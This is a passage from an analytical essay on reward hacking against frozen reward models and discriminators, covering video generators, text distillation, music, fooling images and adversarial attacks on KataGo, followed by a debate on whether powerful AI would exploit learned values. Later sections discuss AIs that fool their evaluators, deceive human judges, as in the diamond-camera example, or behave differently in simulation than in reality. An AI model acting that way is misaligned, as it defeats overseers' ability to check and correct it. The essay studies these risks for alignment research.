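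| Updates | Training reward | Score of real clips | Score of generated clips | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 54.17 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 27.78 | 64.23 |

The reward rose while most of the generated clips stopped moving. The generated clips also became more alike, as in mode collapse. Their spread in the reward model's feature space fell from 1.16 to 0.74 times that of real clips.

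Generated clips outscored real ones even before training began, so scoring above real data does not by itself prove exploitation. The better evidence is that the gap in scores grew from 0.115 to 0.241 as the clips got worse. Standard measures would have missed part of the decline, because a still clip is perfectly consistent from frame to frame. The measure of how consistent the subject's appearance is, for example, rose from 96.35 to 97.59.

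The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, Su and colleagues list a frozen run whose motion score had hardly changed after 500 updates (67.06) but whose image quality had fallen to 60.01. Training exploited the reward in both cases, but different qualities suffered. The reward model may also not have been completely frozen, because it shares most of its network with the generator. Training could therefore raise the score by changing how the shared layers represent a clip, as well as by changing the clip.

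A better reward model delayed the failure. Su and colleagues built four reward models that read different layers of the generator, and counted the updates until fewer than 30% of the clips moved. The model whose scores correlated best with image quality (0.54) lasted 850 updates, and the one that correlated worst (0.37) lasted 290. The other two fell in between, also in order of correlation.

### Why simple co-training also failed

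Su and colleagues next updated the reward model along with the generator, and this collapsed too.

| Reward model | Updates | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| Updated, faster learning | 350 | 83.72 | 62.71 |
| Updated, faster learning | 450 | 16.67 | 57.61 |
| Updated, slower learning | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 |
| Updated, slower learning | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 |
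| CoRe | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 |

At first, simple co-training made the clips livelier than the original generator's. Then motion fell even lower than it had under the frozen reward.

The cause was the generator's target, which was a score of 0.9 for every generated clip. The updated reward model could barely distinguish generated clips from real ones and gave both about 0.55. The generator could never reach the target, so it kept changing in whatever direction still raised the score.

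CoRe, the method Su and colleagues propose, changes the generator's objective in two ways:

- **A relative target.** The generator has to score only as high as a real clip for the same prompt at the same noise level. Once it does, the reward has no further effect. This happened on 44% of the generator's updates.
- **A feature anchor.** A second term pulls the reward model's internal features for a generated clip towards its features for the matching real clip.

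The relative target matters for the argument about optimisers because training no longer pushes scores as high as possible. Su and colleagues isolated its effect by training with each target from the same starting point. Motion fell to 56.9 with the fixed target of 0.9 but stayed at 69.4 with the relative target. Training therefore had to stop rewarding clips for outscoring real ones, as well as update the reward model.

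The feature anchor increased motion by another 12 to 15 points, partly because the generator copied the camera and object movements of the matching real clips. It also made subjects change their appearance more between frames and lowered the image quality of still clips from 70.4 to 66.2. Su and colleagues think the generator was picking up the look of its low-resolution training videos.

Whether CoRe improves on the original generator is less certain. In the main comparison, CoRe averages 84.05 over six quality measures, against 81.38 for the original. But two other runs of the full method, listed in the appendix, average 81.0 and 81.4. On VBench, a wider benchmark, CoRe's total score is 84.92, against 83.96 for the original. The evidence that CoRe prevented the collapse is stronger, although the reported runs end at update 600, and the slower version of simple co-training still looked healthy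 at update 400.

### A frozen discriminator for text

Chi and colleagues ran the most direct test of freezing the reward model. They trained a small language model (the student) using only the written answers of GPT-5-Chat (the teacher). Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's, and keeps updating it while GRPO trains the student to raise its own score.

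For comparison, they built a frozen version:

1. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's answers for one pass through the data.
2. They froze the student and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes.
3. They froze the discriminator and trained the student against it.

After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than the teacher's. The limit was 1,536. With the co-trained discriminator, Chi and colleagues saw no such growth over thousands of steps.

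The density-ratio formula suggests a likely reason, though they did not test it. If the teacher's answers tended to be longer than the student's, extra length would correctly count as a sign of the teacher. A frozen discriminator would keep rewarding length after the student had caught up, just as the frozen score in the bell-curve example kept pushing the generator outwards. An updated discriminator would be trained on overlong answers labelled as the student's and would start to penalise them.

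GAD also produced better students than plain imitation. GPT-4o graded answers against references, with 50 meaning equal quality. A student with 14 billion weights scored 52.1 after GAD and 50.6 after imitation, while the teacher scored 51.7. Human raters preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons. But Chi and colleagues chose which saved copy of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so these scores are not independent evidence that length stayed under control.

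Co-training also depended on the discriminator's initial training. For a student with 7 billion weights, GAD scored 50.8 with that training and 49.0 without it, slightly below the 49.2 for plain imitation.

Ma and colleagues later reran GAD with three other judges. Averaged over four sets of prompts, GAD beat imitation for that student by 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, depending on the judge. For a student from the Llama family, the gains were 1.1, 2.4 and 1.7 points. The argument for co-training in text therefore depends more on avoiding the runaway than on a large improvement in quality.

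### Adding a discriminator for live music

In music, exploiting the reward produced dull, repetitive output rather than nonsense. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without knowing the next note. Frozen reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and fixed rules penalised faults such as long silences. The policy learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. One musician complained that an earlier system trained on similar rewards "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

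The researchers then added a discriminator that compared the policy's chord sequences with those of real songs. In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and variety estimates the number of distinct patterns in the output.

| Training | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Frozen rewards | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Frozen rewards and a co-trained discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
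| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety and slightly improved harmony. Switching from one reinforcement-learning algorithm to another gave a similar result. Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the systems. They rated the new one significantly higher than the earlier system for adapting quickly and giving them a sense of control, but those two systems also differed in their training data.

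This is good evidence for adding a discriminator based on real data, but weaker evidence for updating it, because Wu and colleagues did not try keeping it frozen throughout. Occasional updates seem to have been enough, since their discriminator was frozen most of the time. After the first 200 policy updates, they updated it only when the policy's recent outputs had begun to score well, which happened 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates.

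The discriminator also missed a flaw that no real song contains, even though it was still learning from real songs at the time. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, the policy began to produce invalid sequences, for example by breaking the required pattern in which a chord starts and is then held. Restoring just the penalty for invalid output solved the problem. A written rule can therefore be more dependable than a learned score when the requirement is easy to state.

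### Whether retraining removes flaws or moves them

Co-training corrects the flaws that the optimiser has already found. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such corrections make a network hard to fool. They took pattern-encoded images that had fooled a network, added them to the dataset as a new class called "fooling images", and trained a new network on it. They then evolved more images against the new network.

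On handwritten digits, each retrained network learned to reject the old fooling images, but new ones were as easy to find as before. After 15 rounds of retraining, fooling images made up 25% of the training data, yet evolutionary search could still find unrecognisable images that the newest network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered the classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. This required 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of images in an ordinary class. Retraining with only as many fooling images as an ordinary class had did not prevent fooling.

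Nguyen and colleagues then gave the retrained network 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures, which use the same encoding as the fooling images. It put 45 of them in the "fooling images" class, so it had learned to detect the style of the encoding, whether or not a picture showed a real object. The researchers suggest that this is easier with photographs than with digits, because the evolved patterns resemble photographs less than they resemble pen strokes. The drop to 11.7% therefore shows resistance to one method of attack. They did not report attacking the retrained network with plain static or gradient ascent, which would have avoided that style.

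Flaws can also come back. Pathak and Dufour's generators alternated between two sets of flaws when they had to fool only the most recent classifier. Ma and colleagues describe how this could happen with a language model. Suppose a student makes up facts, then starts refusing to answer after an update. Its latest answers contain few invented facts, so the discriminator gets little further training against them, even though the student could easily start inventing facts again.

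Their remedy is to keep old examples. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, each containing a prompt, the teacher's answer and a past student answer. The student still learns only from its new answers. In the example with answers A and B, mixing in older answers, half A and half B, narrows the score gap from 2.77 to 2.01, so the reward depends less on any single version of the student.

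Compared with ordinary GAD, the pool raised the average grade by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two students and three judges. It also made the discriminator more stable. In one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues tested each discriminator on the student's newest answers before every update. The ordinary discriminator scored the student above the teacher more often than not in six of these tests, compared with one for the discriminator with the pool.

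These results show that old examples help, but not that they stop old flaws from returning, because Ma and colleagues did not track individual flaws. The pool also holds only about 16 steps' worth of comparisons from a 748-step training run, so it could not supply the discriminator with examples of a flaw that disappeared a hundred steps earlier.

Retraining thus appears to move a reward model's flaws more reliably than it removes them. That can still be enough to train a good generator, because the generator takes small steps from its current outputs and the next update can penalise a new flaw before it spreads. This protection lasts only while the updates continue. None of these experiments shows that the final reward model, once frozen, would be safe against a new and stronger search, and Farnia and Ozdaglar's finished GANs failed that kind of test.

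### What co-training needs

An updated reward model has to learn from something more reliable than its own scores. Every co-training experiment here used outside examples for this.

| Experiment | Trusted examples | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Eight pictures per prompt | Another image generator, Qwen-Image |
| Su and colleagues | Preferred and rejected clips for each prompt | A dataset of video preferences |
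| Chi and colleagues | Answers to 200,000 prompts | GPT-5-Chat |
| Wu and colleagues | About 23,000 melodies with chords | Collections of pop and folk songs |

The set of reference examples need not always be large. In the version with DINOv2, Mao and colleagues got nearly the same similarity to the references with 200 pictures as with 1,000. But the examples have to be relevant to what the policy currently produces, and the policy picks up their characteristics. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the generator learned to draw anime, as intended, although the reward did not measure whether anime is better than photography.

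A discriminator rewards resemblance to its trusted examples rather than quality. Suppose the teacher gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time and the student gives it 10% of the time. The density ratio is 0.1, so the optimal score includes a penalty of 2.3, even if that kind of answer is the best one available. Conversely, the discriminator rewards a bad habit that the teacher has and the student lacks.

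Su and colleagues tried to separate quality from resemblance by adding real clips labelled as poor, for example because they were static or unstable. Their reward model had to score good real clips above both generated clips and poor real ones. This gives the model some information about quality, but only about the aspects the labels cover.

Fresh human judgements of the policy's outputs would avoid the dependence on resemblance to existing examples, because people can prefer a new output to all of them. But these judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and Su and colleagues point out that their generator moved away from the reward model's training data within a few hundred updates. Co-training with trusted examples avoids the delay by automatically labelling each new output as worse than the reference. This costs almost nothing, but the label is correct only while the policy is worse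 than its examples. By GPT-4o's grades, Chi and colleagues' largest student slightly outperformed its teacher, yet the discriminator's training data would still have labelled every one of the student's answers as worse than the teacher's.

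## Does the face example show that powerful AI would exploit learned values?

Grace's point about faces was a reply to a 2009 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that human value is fragile. He argued that an AI missing a single component of human value might produce a future worth almost nothing. In one of his examples, an AI that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

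Grace answered that this shows only what happens when a component is missing, whereas a network that learns from many examples usually makes small errors. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but networks trained on faces do not leave out noses. Grace found almost no anatomically odd faces on a website that displays StyleGAN's output, although one was made of green goo.

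### The exchange of 2022

Ronny Fernandez, who then put the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at 60–70% or higher, thought this was the best part of Grace's essay and asked Nate Soares of MIRI for a response. Soares wrote on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Soares accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but objected that when someone asks for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face.

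In the online discussion that followed, critics objected that nobody generates faces this way. A GAN or a diffusion model draws samples, and spending more computation on sampling does not push the picture towards an extreme of "faceness". One commenter thought a machine-learning researcher would take Soares's request to mean the image the generator produces from the centre of its input space, which for StyleGAN2 is an ordinary face.

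Ege Erdil, who had been discussing the essay with Fernandez, replied that people avoid maximising a frozen discriminator because they know it would fail. The example was meant to show what happens when someone connects a strong optimiser to a model that is unreliable away from its training data. A generator avoids this problem by imitating its data, but then it produces only things that resemble that data.

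Both sides were largely right about images. Erdil guessed that the image a GAN's discriminator scores highest would not look like a face. The pixel search in CoachGAN fits that guess, since it produced blurred pictures that the discriminator still accepted. Erdil also predicted that a generator trained against a frozen discriminator would find some defect and focus entirely on exploiting it, and Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments support this. But none of this contradicts Grace's essay. As one defender of the essay pointed out, Grace never claimed that face classifiers withstand optimisation, only that learned models of complicated things do not leave out important parts. The same defender doubted that a safe AI needs a score that no optimiser can exploit.

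The two sides in this dispute are not simply AI optimists and AI pessimists. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace but still found the essay's arguments unconvincing. Erdil had heard that Grace put the risk at about 8%.

### Learning values, scoring with them and caring about them

Much of the disagreement came from running together three claims:

- Networks cannot learn anything as complicated as human values.
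- Networks can learn to judge ordinary cases well, but the learned score fails when something optimises against it.
- A capable AI will understand human values and not act on them.

Lifelike faces are good evidence that networks can learn complicated concepts. They are weak evidence about whether a learned score stays accurate when outputs are optimised against it, which was Soares's subject, and no evidence about what an AI will care about.

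Participants disagreed about whether anyone serious had ever made the "cannot learn" claim. Some insisted that MIRI's worry had always been that an AI would know what people value and not care. Others quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky said the real problem was communication, because no training data could fully mark out the boundaries of a category like "good". In the same essay, he mocked the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing chess games so that it could generate winning ones. One participant said AlphaZero had since done roughly that, and another answered that the strongest game-playing programs also needed tree search.

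An earlier dispute, also about faces, shows how the claims differ. Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that any superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could know exactly what Hibbard had meant and still pursue whatever the trained score rewarded.

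Even an accurate model of human values is no help if an AI acquires it only after becoming too capable for anyone to change its goals. The success of image networks is mildly encouraging, since they learned to recognise faces long before any AI was dangerous. Sceptics replied that "good" is much harder to learn than "face", because people's values change as they reflect, and even a very clever person could not say exactly where that reflection would lead.

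Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, relying less on learned scores. They argue that training an AI to behave well leaves it with preferences only loosely connected to that behaviour, much as evolution selected people for eating energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. This claim about what an AI will care about could be true even if learned scores were perfectly robust, so frozen discriminators provide no evidence for or against it.

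Fernandez and Erdil also discussed how to measure the gap between two sets of values. Erdil disliked reducing it to one number. Fernandez suggested this one:

d = U(x_U) − U(x_V)

Here U is a person's own measure of value, V is somebody else's, x_U is the best possible world according to U, and x_V is the best according to V. The distance d is what the person loses by getting x_V instead of x_U.

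This measure can be large even when two scores agree almost everywhere. In the bell-curve example, the flawed score overestimated the true value by less than 0.001 on average. If x can range up to 10, the best outcome has a true value of 3, but the flawed score is highest at x = 10, where the true value is −4, so d is 7. Grace's remark about small errors concerns the average error, while Soares's reply concerns d.

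Erdil expected d to be very large even between himself and Fernandez, and Fernandez agreed. By this standard, almost any two people have dangerously different values. Yet people routinely let each other make decisions, and they can do so because nobody pushes the world all the way to x_V. How alarming d is therefore depends on how hard an AI would optimise.

### The argument in five premises

The argument from the face example to dangerous AI needs five premises. Here, an evaluator is any network that scores how good plans or outcomes are.

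1. A learned evaluator is reliable only for inputs like those in its training data.
2. Strong optimisation finds inputs unlike those in the training data.
3. Powerful AI will maximise the score of a learned evaluator.
4. The errors that this exposes will be harmful, not merely useless.
5. Nobody will be able to correct the errors in time.

The experiments with images and reward models are mainly relevant to the first two premises. The last three premises are about how people will build and use future systems.

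### Premise 1: blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Small image classifiers from 2014 may be poor guides to very capable systems. One critic noted that computers could recognise images at a superhuman level years before they could generate realistic ones. If the same is true of plans, judging them should be easier than producing them, so an AI good enough to make dangerous plans would already be excellent at evaluating them.

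Erdil's counterexample was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its training rewarded only winning, so it plays pointless moves when it is far ahead. These moves will mislead a player who wants to learn good style from it. Erdil added that AlphaGo has not learned how to play positions that never arise in real games.

Better evidence appeared within weeks. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. KataGo combines a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a search that looks ahead. The researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo running with enough search to be superhuman, although human amateurs can beat the adversary.

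Its best-known method works like this:

1. The adversary establishes a small group of stones in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary quietly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo does not notice that the ring is in danger until it is too late, and loses all of it.

People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

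Attempts to repair the weakness have had limited success. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences, training a new adversary against each. KataGo's developers had already added ring positions to its training, and a new adversary beat that version 91% of the time. After nine rounds of training KataGo against successive adversaries, the next adversary won 81% of games. A program built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, lost 78% of its games. Each defence helped against attacks it had encountered, but most successful attacks were new variations on the ring. Pathak and Dufour's generators also produced new flaws whenever a frozen classifier penalised the old ones.

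This is strong evidence that general ability does not remove blind spots. Go should be an easy case, since the rules are exact, a program can generate unlimited practice games, and nobody disputes who won. An evaluator of human values would have none of these advantages.

The KataGo attack is weaker evidence about an AI planning by itself. The adversary was a separate program, rewarded for finding KataGo's errors and given huge numbers of games to find them in. KataGo's own search was designed to find winning moves. It sometimes led to positions that its network overrates, but it didn't target them.

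There is also some reason for optimism about defences. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that attackers use gradient-based optimisation to find a classifier's failures, and that adversarial training, the defence proposed by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, uses it too. More computing power therefore helps the defender as well as the attacker. Adversarial training clearly worked to a degree in the image experiments, since it made a frozen classifier's gradients useful for drawing recognisable objects. In Go, the attacker has so far kept the advantage.

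Giving an AI a goal that it need not learn from examples would also avoid the premise. One commenter proposed human empowerment, meaning people's ability to achieve whatever they may turn out to want. The commenter argued that options are the safest stand-in for unknown values because having more of them helps with nearly every goal. But the commenter conceded that any practical system would have to approximate empowerment, and an optimiser might exploit the approximation.

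### Premise 2: whether optimisation must leave familiar ground

Optimisation can stay in the region where a score is accurate. Quantilizers and KL penalties are designed to keep it there, and the image searches that stayed close to a trained generator's outputs produced good pictures.

The objection to relying on such limits is that they sacrifice quality to keep outputs typical. A commenter who defended Soares argued that this does little harm with faces, because faces are common in the training data. The commenter predicted that if a diffusion model were trained on every kind of image except faces, then guided towards "face" with a classifier, it would be difficult or impossible to get a face that isn't nightmarish. The commenter also thought that most good futures would look strange to people today, so an AI that kept to the familiar could not reach them.

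A KL penalty cannot solve this because, as the bell-curve example showed, it contains no information about where the score is wrong. A penalty weak enough to allow unfamiliar good outcomes also allows unfamiliar bad ones.

Critics answered that a planner can gradually come to treat new kinds of plan as normal by simulating their consequences and retraining on the simulations, and that people also manage to plan for strange futures. But this extends the part of the system that models what is possible. Somebody still has to supply the evaluator with new judgements about those possibilities.

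Erdil pointed out that even an AI that only samples will eventually encounter extreme cases. Nobody minds if a face generator produces one monstrous face in a quadrillion. But an AI that makes enough decisions will also reach cases that rare, and a guarantee about its average behaviour does not limit the damage in any one of them.

Another of Erdil's examples has held up less well. Erdil recalled a talk about designing proteins by training a network to predict their properties, freezing it, and searching for the protein with the best prediction, which gave "garbage". In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues published BindCraft, which uses a similar method with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting protein structures. It passes gradients back through the frozen network to adjust the protein's sequence. A second network then redesigns much of the sequence, and further predictions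 filter out poor candidates before anyone makes the protein. Between 10% and 100% of the designs tested in the laboratory attached to their target, depending on the target. So a frozen score can guide a search to something new that works in the real world, at least when the score captures real physics, independent checks catch its errors, and a failed design wastes only a little laboratory time.

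### Premise 3: maximisers and planners that sample

The most detailed objection in the 2022 discussion was that a powerful AI could plan in the way diffusion models draw. The critic who raised it was unsure whether anyone had tried. In fact Michael Janner and colleagues had published such a planner, Diffuser, a few months earlier. It treats a plan as a kind of picture:

1. A diffusion model learns from recorded trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions.
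2. To make a plan, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, shaping the whole sequence at once.
3. A second network, which predicts how much reward a trajectory will earn, nudges each step towards higher reward.
4. The agent carries out the first action and then plans again.

If p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ in the training data and J(τ) is its predicted reward, the planner is meant to sample from a distribution proportional to p(τ) · exp(J(τ)). This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. The critic argued that such a planner looks for a realistic trajectory that is also good, rather than the trajectory with the highest J, just as an image model prompted for a happy child samples from realistic pictures of happy children.

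For that reason, some participants thought the discussion was comparing the wrong things. Grace's face generator turns noise into faces that people judge realistic. The equivalent system for values would turn noise into plans that people judge to have good consequences, and it would not need to maximise a score to do so.

Diffusion planning therefore shows that Premise 3 does not always hold, but it does not show that sampling is safe, because guidance still favours high-scoring plans. The critic acknowledged that stronger guidance gives plans with higher predicted reward that are increasingly unrealistic. Erdil added that a model trained on human actions will propose only what people would think of, including their mistakes. Some of those actions are dangerous. For example, a person might well build an AI that maximises a score, so even a quantilizer might select that action.

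Another participant doubted that developers would settle for sampling, because imitation yields roughly human performance and going further has generally required reinforcement learning, which shows the failures that worried Soares. This has matched what developers do in practice reasonably well. They train language models by imitation first and then apply reinforcement learning, often against a learned reward model.

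"Maximising an evaluator" can mean two things here, though. In training, an algorithm adjusts a network so that its outputs score higher. In planning, the finished network itself searches for actions that some evaluator would score highly. Every reward-hacking experiment described earlier involved training. The video generator's clips stopped moving because training strengthened whatever had scored well, not because the generator planned to fool its reward model. Such a system can inherit habits that exploit the evaluator's errors, but unlike an AI that plans against its evaluator, it doesn't go on looking for new errors after training stops.

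### Turner's case against agents that exploit their evaluators

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in November 2022 that developers should not build agents that aim to find plans an evaluator rates highly. By that standard, any plan that tricks the evaluator into giving a huge rating is excellent. The evaluator must then withstand an adversary that is as intelligent as the agent and becomes more capable whenever the agent does. In Turner's view, trying to make the evaluator strong enough is a mistake, because the design itself creates the adversary.

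Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school, and compares two ways the boy could turn out. In one, he cares about working hard. In the other, he cares about how highly his mental model of his mother would rate his behaviour. The two boys act alike at first. But if the second boy thinks of something that would make the imagined mother give an absurdly high rating, such as a clever form of words that confuses her, he has a reason to do it. The first boy has no reason to, because it would not involve working hard.

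An agent like the first boy still evaluates plans, such as studying tonight or tomorrow, and chooses the one that seems better. His judgement can be wrong, and a stranger could probably construct a situation that would fool him, but he isn't looking for the situations in which his judgement is most wrong. If he understands that searching too widely tends to turn up plans that merely look good, he has a reason to avoid such a search, because being fooled would defeat his purpose. Turner therefore thinks an agent's values need not be robust against every possible input.

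The most direct answer to Soares's reply is that the most face-like image does look monstrous, but a well-designed agent would never search for it. An artist who likes drawing faces, for example, does not search all possible images for the one that most excites the brain's face area.

Turner's distinction leaves part of the problem unsolved. Any agent that compares many plans and picks the one that looks best will tend to pick one it has overrated, even if it has no wish to deceive itself. This does no harm if the plans are all equally good, but it does if the largest errors occur on harmful plans. An agent that knows this can search less or discount extreme estimates, but it has to know roughly where its errors lie.

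The other difficulty is training an agent to be like the first child rather than the second. Both children behave well whenever the mother can observe them, so rewarding good behaviour does not favour one over the other. Turner gives a reason to aim for agents that care about the thing itself, and notes that people are often like that, which suggests such agents are possible, but does not give a method for training them. Premise 3 is therefore unsettled, because developers do not have to build an agent that maximises an evaluator, but no known procedure guarantees that they have not built one.

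### Premise 4: useless plans and harmful ones

A picture that looks like static but scores highly as a face is useless and harmless. The critic who proposed diffusion planning thought the same would hold for plans, because the counterpart of a grotesque face is a plan that makes no sense and would fail. A dangerous planner would be more like an image model that is asked for a happy child and returns an ultra-realistic picture of a corpse. That happens when a model is good at making things realistic but bad at telling good from bad.

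The comparison helps separate two kinds of error. Suppose an AI has a world model, which predicts what a plan will lead to, and an evaluator, which scores the predicted result. If the world model is wrong, the AI expects something that doesn't happen, and usually the plan just fails. A failed plan can still do damage, as when a badly designed bridge collapses. If the world model is right and the evaluator is wrong, the plan works but the result is bad. Better planning reduces the first kind of error and makes the second kind more serious.

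Fooling inputs are not necessarily harmless just because they are unrealistic. Any screen can display a fooling image, which is unrealistic only in the sense that the world doesn't normally produce such pictures. An AI can use an accurate world model to rule out plans that could never work, but this doesn't rule out outcomes that nobody has seen before, where the evaluator is least reliable. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces, for example, would be bizarre, but a capable enough AI could make them.

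Evidence from real systems is mixed. Training against frozen reward models has produced blurred videos, overlong answers and repetitive chords, all of which are nuisances. However, some of the failures are closer to realistic outputs of the wrong kind than to noise. For example, a video in which nothing moves can be sharp and realistic but still not what was wanted.

The harm from errors in an AI's learned values also depends on how far the AI pursues those values. Erdil did not expect an AI to turn the universe into something valueless, and thought it more likely that AIs would mostly do what people expect but occasionally make very harmful mistakes, or that society would gradually drift towards a distorted version of its values. Fernandez expected AIs with different goals to strike bargains and in effect merge into one agent, whose goal would "rhyme" with human goals but whose ideal world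 would still be horrible. Neither prediction follows from the behaviour of image networks. The harm in Fernandez's scenario comes from the merged agent's power and its pursuit of one goal to the limit, which has to be established separately under Premise 3.

### Looking good and being good

Fernandez and Erdil agreed that people are much better at judging whether a picture looks like a face than whether a plan will turn out well. This difference between faces and values does not depend on frozen discriminators. People's judgement of faces is nearly perfect, and it is very hard to make an image that looks like a face to them but isn't a picture of one.

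Fernandez illustrated this with an example from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. An AI has to keep a diamond safe in a room, and people check on the diamond through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, everything looks fine. An AI trained on human judgements might learn to predict whether a person watching the camera would believe the diamond is there, instead of whether it is there. The two predictions match on every example that people can label correctly. Erdil suggested that predicting the observer's belief might even be easier to learn, because a person can be simpler to model than the world.

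One commenter objected that people aren't perfect judges of faces either. Tests by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues support this, but the participants were judging whether a face was genuine. Someone who wants a picture for an advertisement only needs it to look right, so a face that fools people is good enough. Fooling people isn't enough in most decisions that matter. For example, a medicine may look effective to a patient without being effective.

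We also have no reason to think that human judgement would stay reliable under unlimited optimisation, even for faces. A commenter suspected that the image that most strongly activates one person's face-recognition circuits would look rather monstrous. The search against TRIBE v2 suggests the same, though it optimised predicted brain responses rather than actual ones.

A commenter who defended Soares argued that optimising against an evaluator would still go wrong by default even if the evaluator agreed exactly with an army of careful human judges, and so had no fooling inputs of its own. The AI could produce outcomes that look good to the judges but are not. To prevent this, the judges would have to make deceiving them at least as hard as doing the task properly. The reply was that testing in simulations would expose deception, and that a capable AI's own knowledge of the world would help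 people to evaluate its plans. That reply works only if people can get at the knowledge, which is again the problem of eliciting it.

By the end of their conversation, Fernandez thought the face example showed that the problem was people's inability to label examples reliably, rather than human values being too complicated to learn. Erdil agreed that labelling was a large part of the problem, but still thought fragility mattered because a powerful optimiser could magnify a small error before anyone noticed it.

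### Premise 5: correcting errors in time

Critics called the frozen discriminator a straw man. As a planner improves, developers can retrain its evaluator along with it, as GAN training does. They can also test the AI in a sealed simulation and spend far more time examining its plans than the plans take to carry out.

Erdil accepted that this works for faces and explained why using a distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes tasks, credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In a low-stakes task, no single mistake matters much. If an image model returns rubbish for some prompt, its developers add the case to the training data. People see lifelike faces today partly because many earlier failures reached users and developers fixed them. In a high-stakes task, one mistake could be irreversible, so there may be no chance to learn from it.

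Their disagreement about numbers shows what is at stake. Fernandez would feel much better about an AI that went wrong once in a million times. Erdil would not, because many such AIs would each make many decisions. If every decision carries an independent risk p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in N decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% after a million decisions and 99.995% after ten million. But most decisions cannot cause a disaster, and people can add checks to those that can. Mistakes may also be correlated, which could make disasters rarer overall or make many systems fail at once. The calculation shows that reliability on ordinary tasks is not enough, but not how many decisions are irreversible.

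Erdil cited an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to reach very high reliability on a simple task. The researchers wanted a language model to continue stories without anyone in them getting hurt, so they trained a classifier to reject violent continuations and paid people to find cases it missed. Retraining on those cases roughly doubled the time people needed to find another, from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool. That is real progress, but an attacker could still find a missed case in about half an hour.

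Co-training reward models was also only a partial success, because it gave protection only while the updates continued. One commenter had raised the same worry about reinforcement learning methods in which an "actor" learns to raise its score from a "critic". When people stop providing labels, the critic stops improving and the actor can exploit it. Once the AI's plans go beyond what people can check, its newest behaviour is also the hardest for them to label.

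A simulation helps with this only to the extent that it resembles the real world. It can reveal a disastrous plan without anyone being harmed, but it cannot reveal errors that arise only in situations it leaves out. An AI that can distinguish the simulation from the real world may also behave differently in each.
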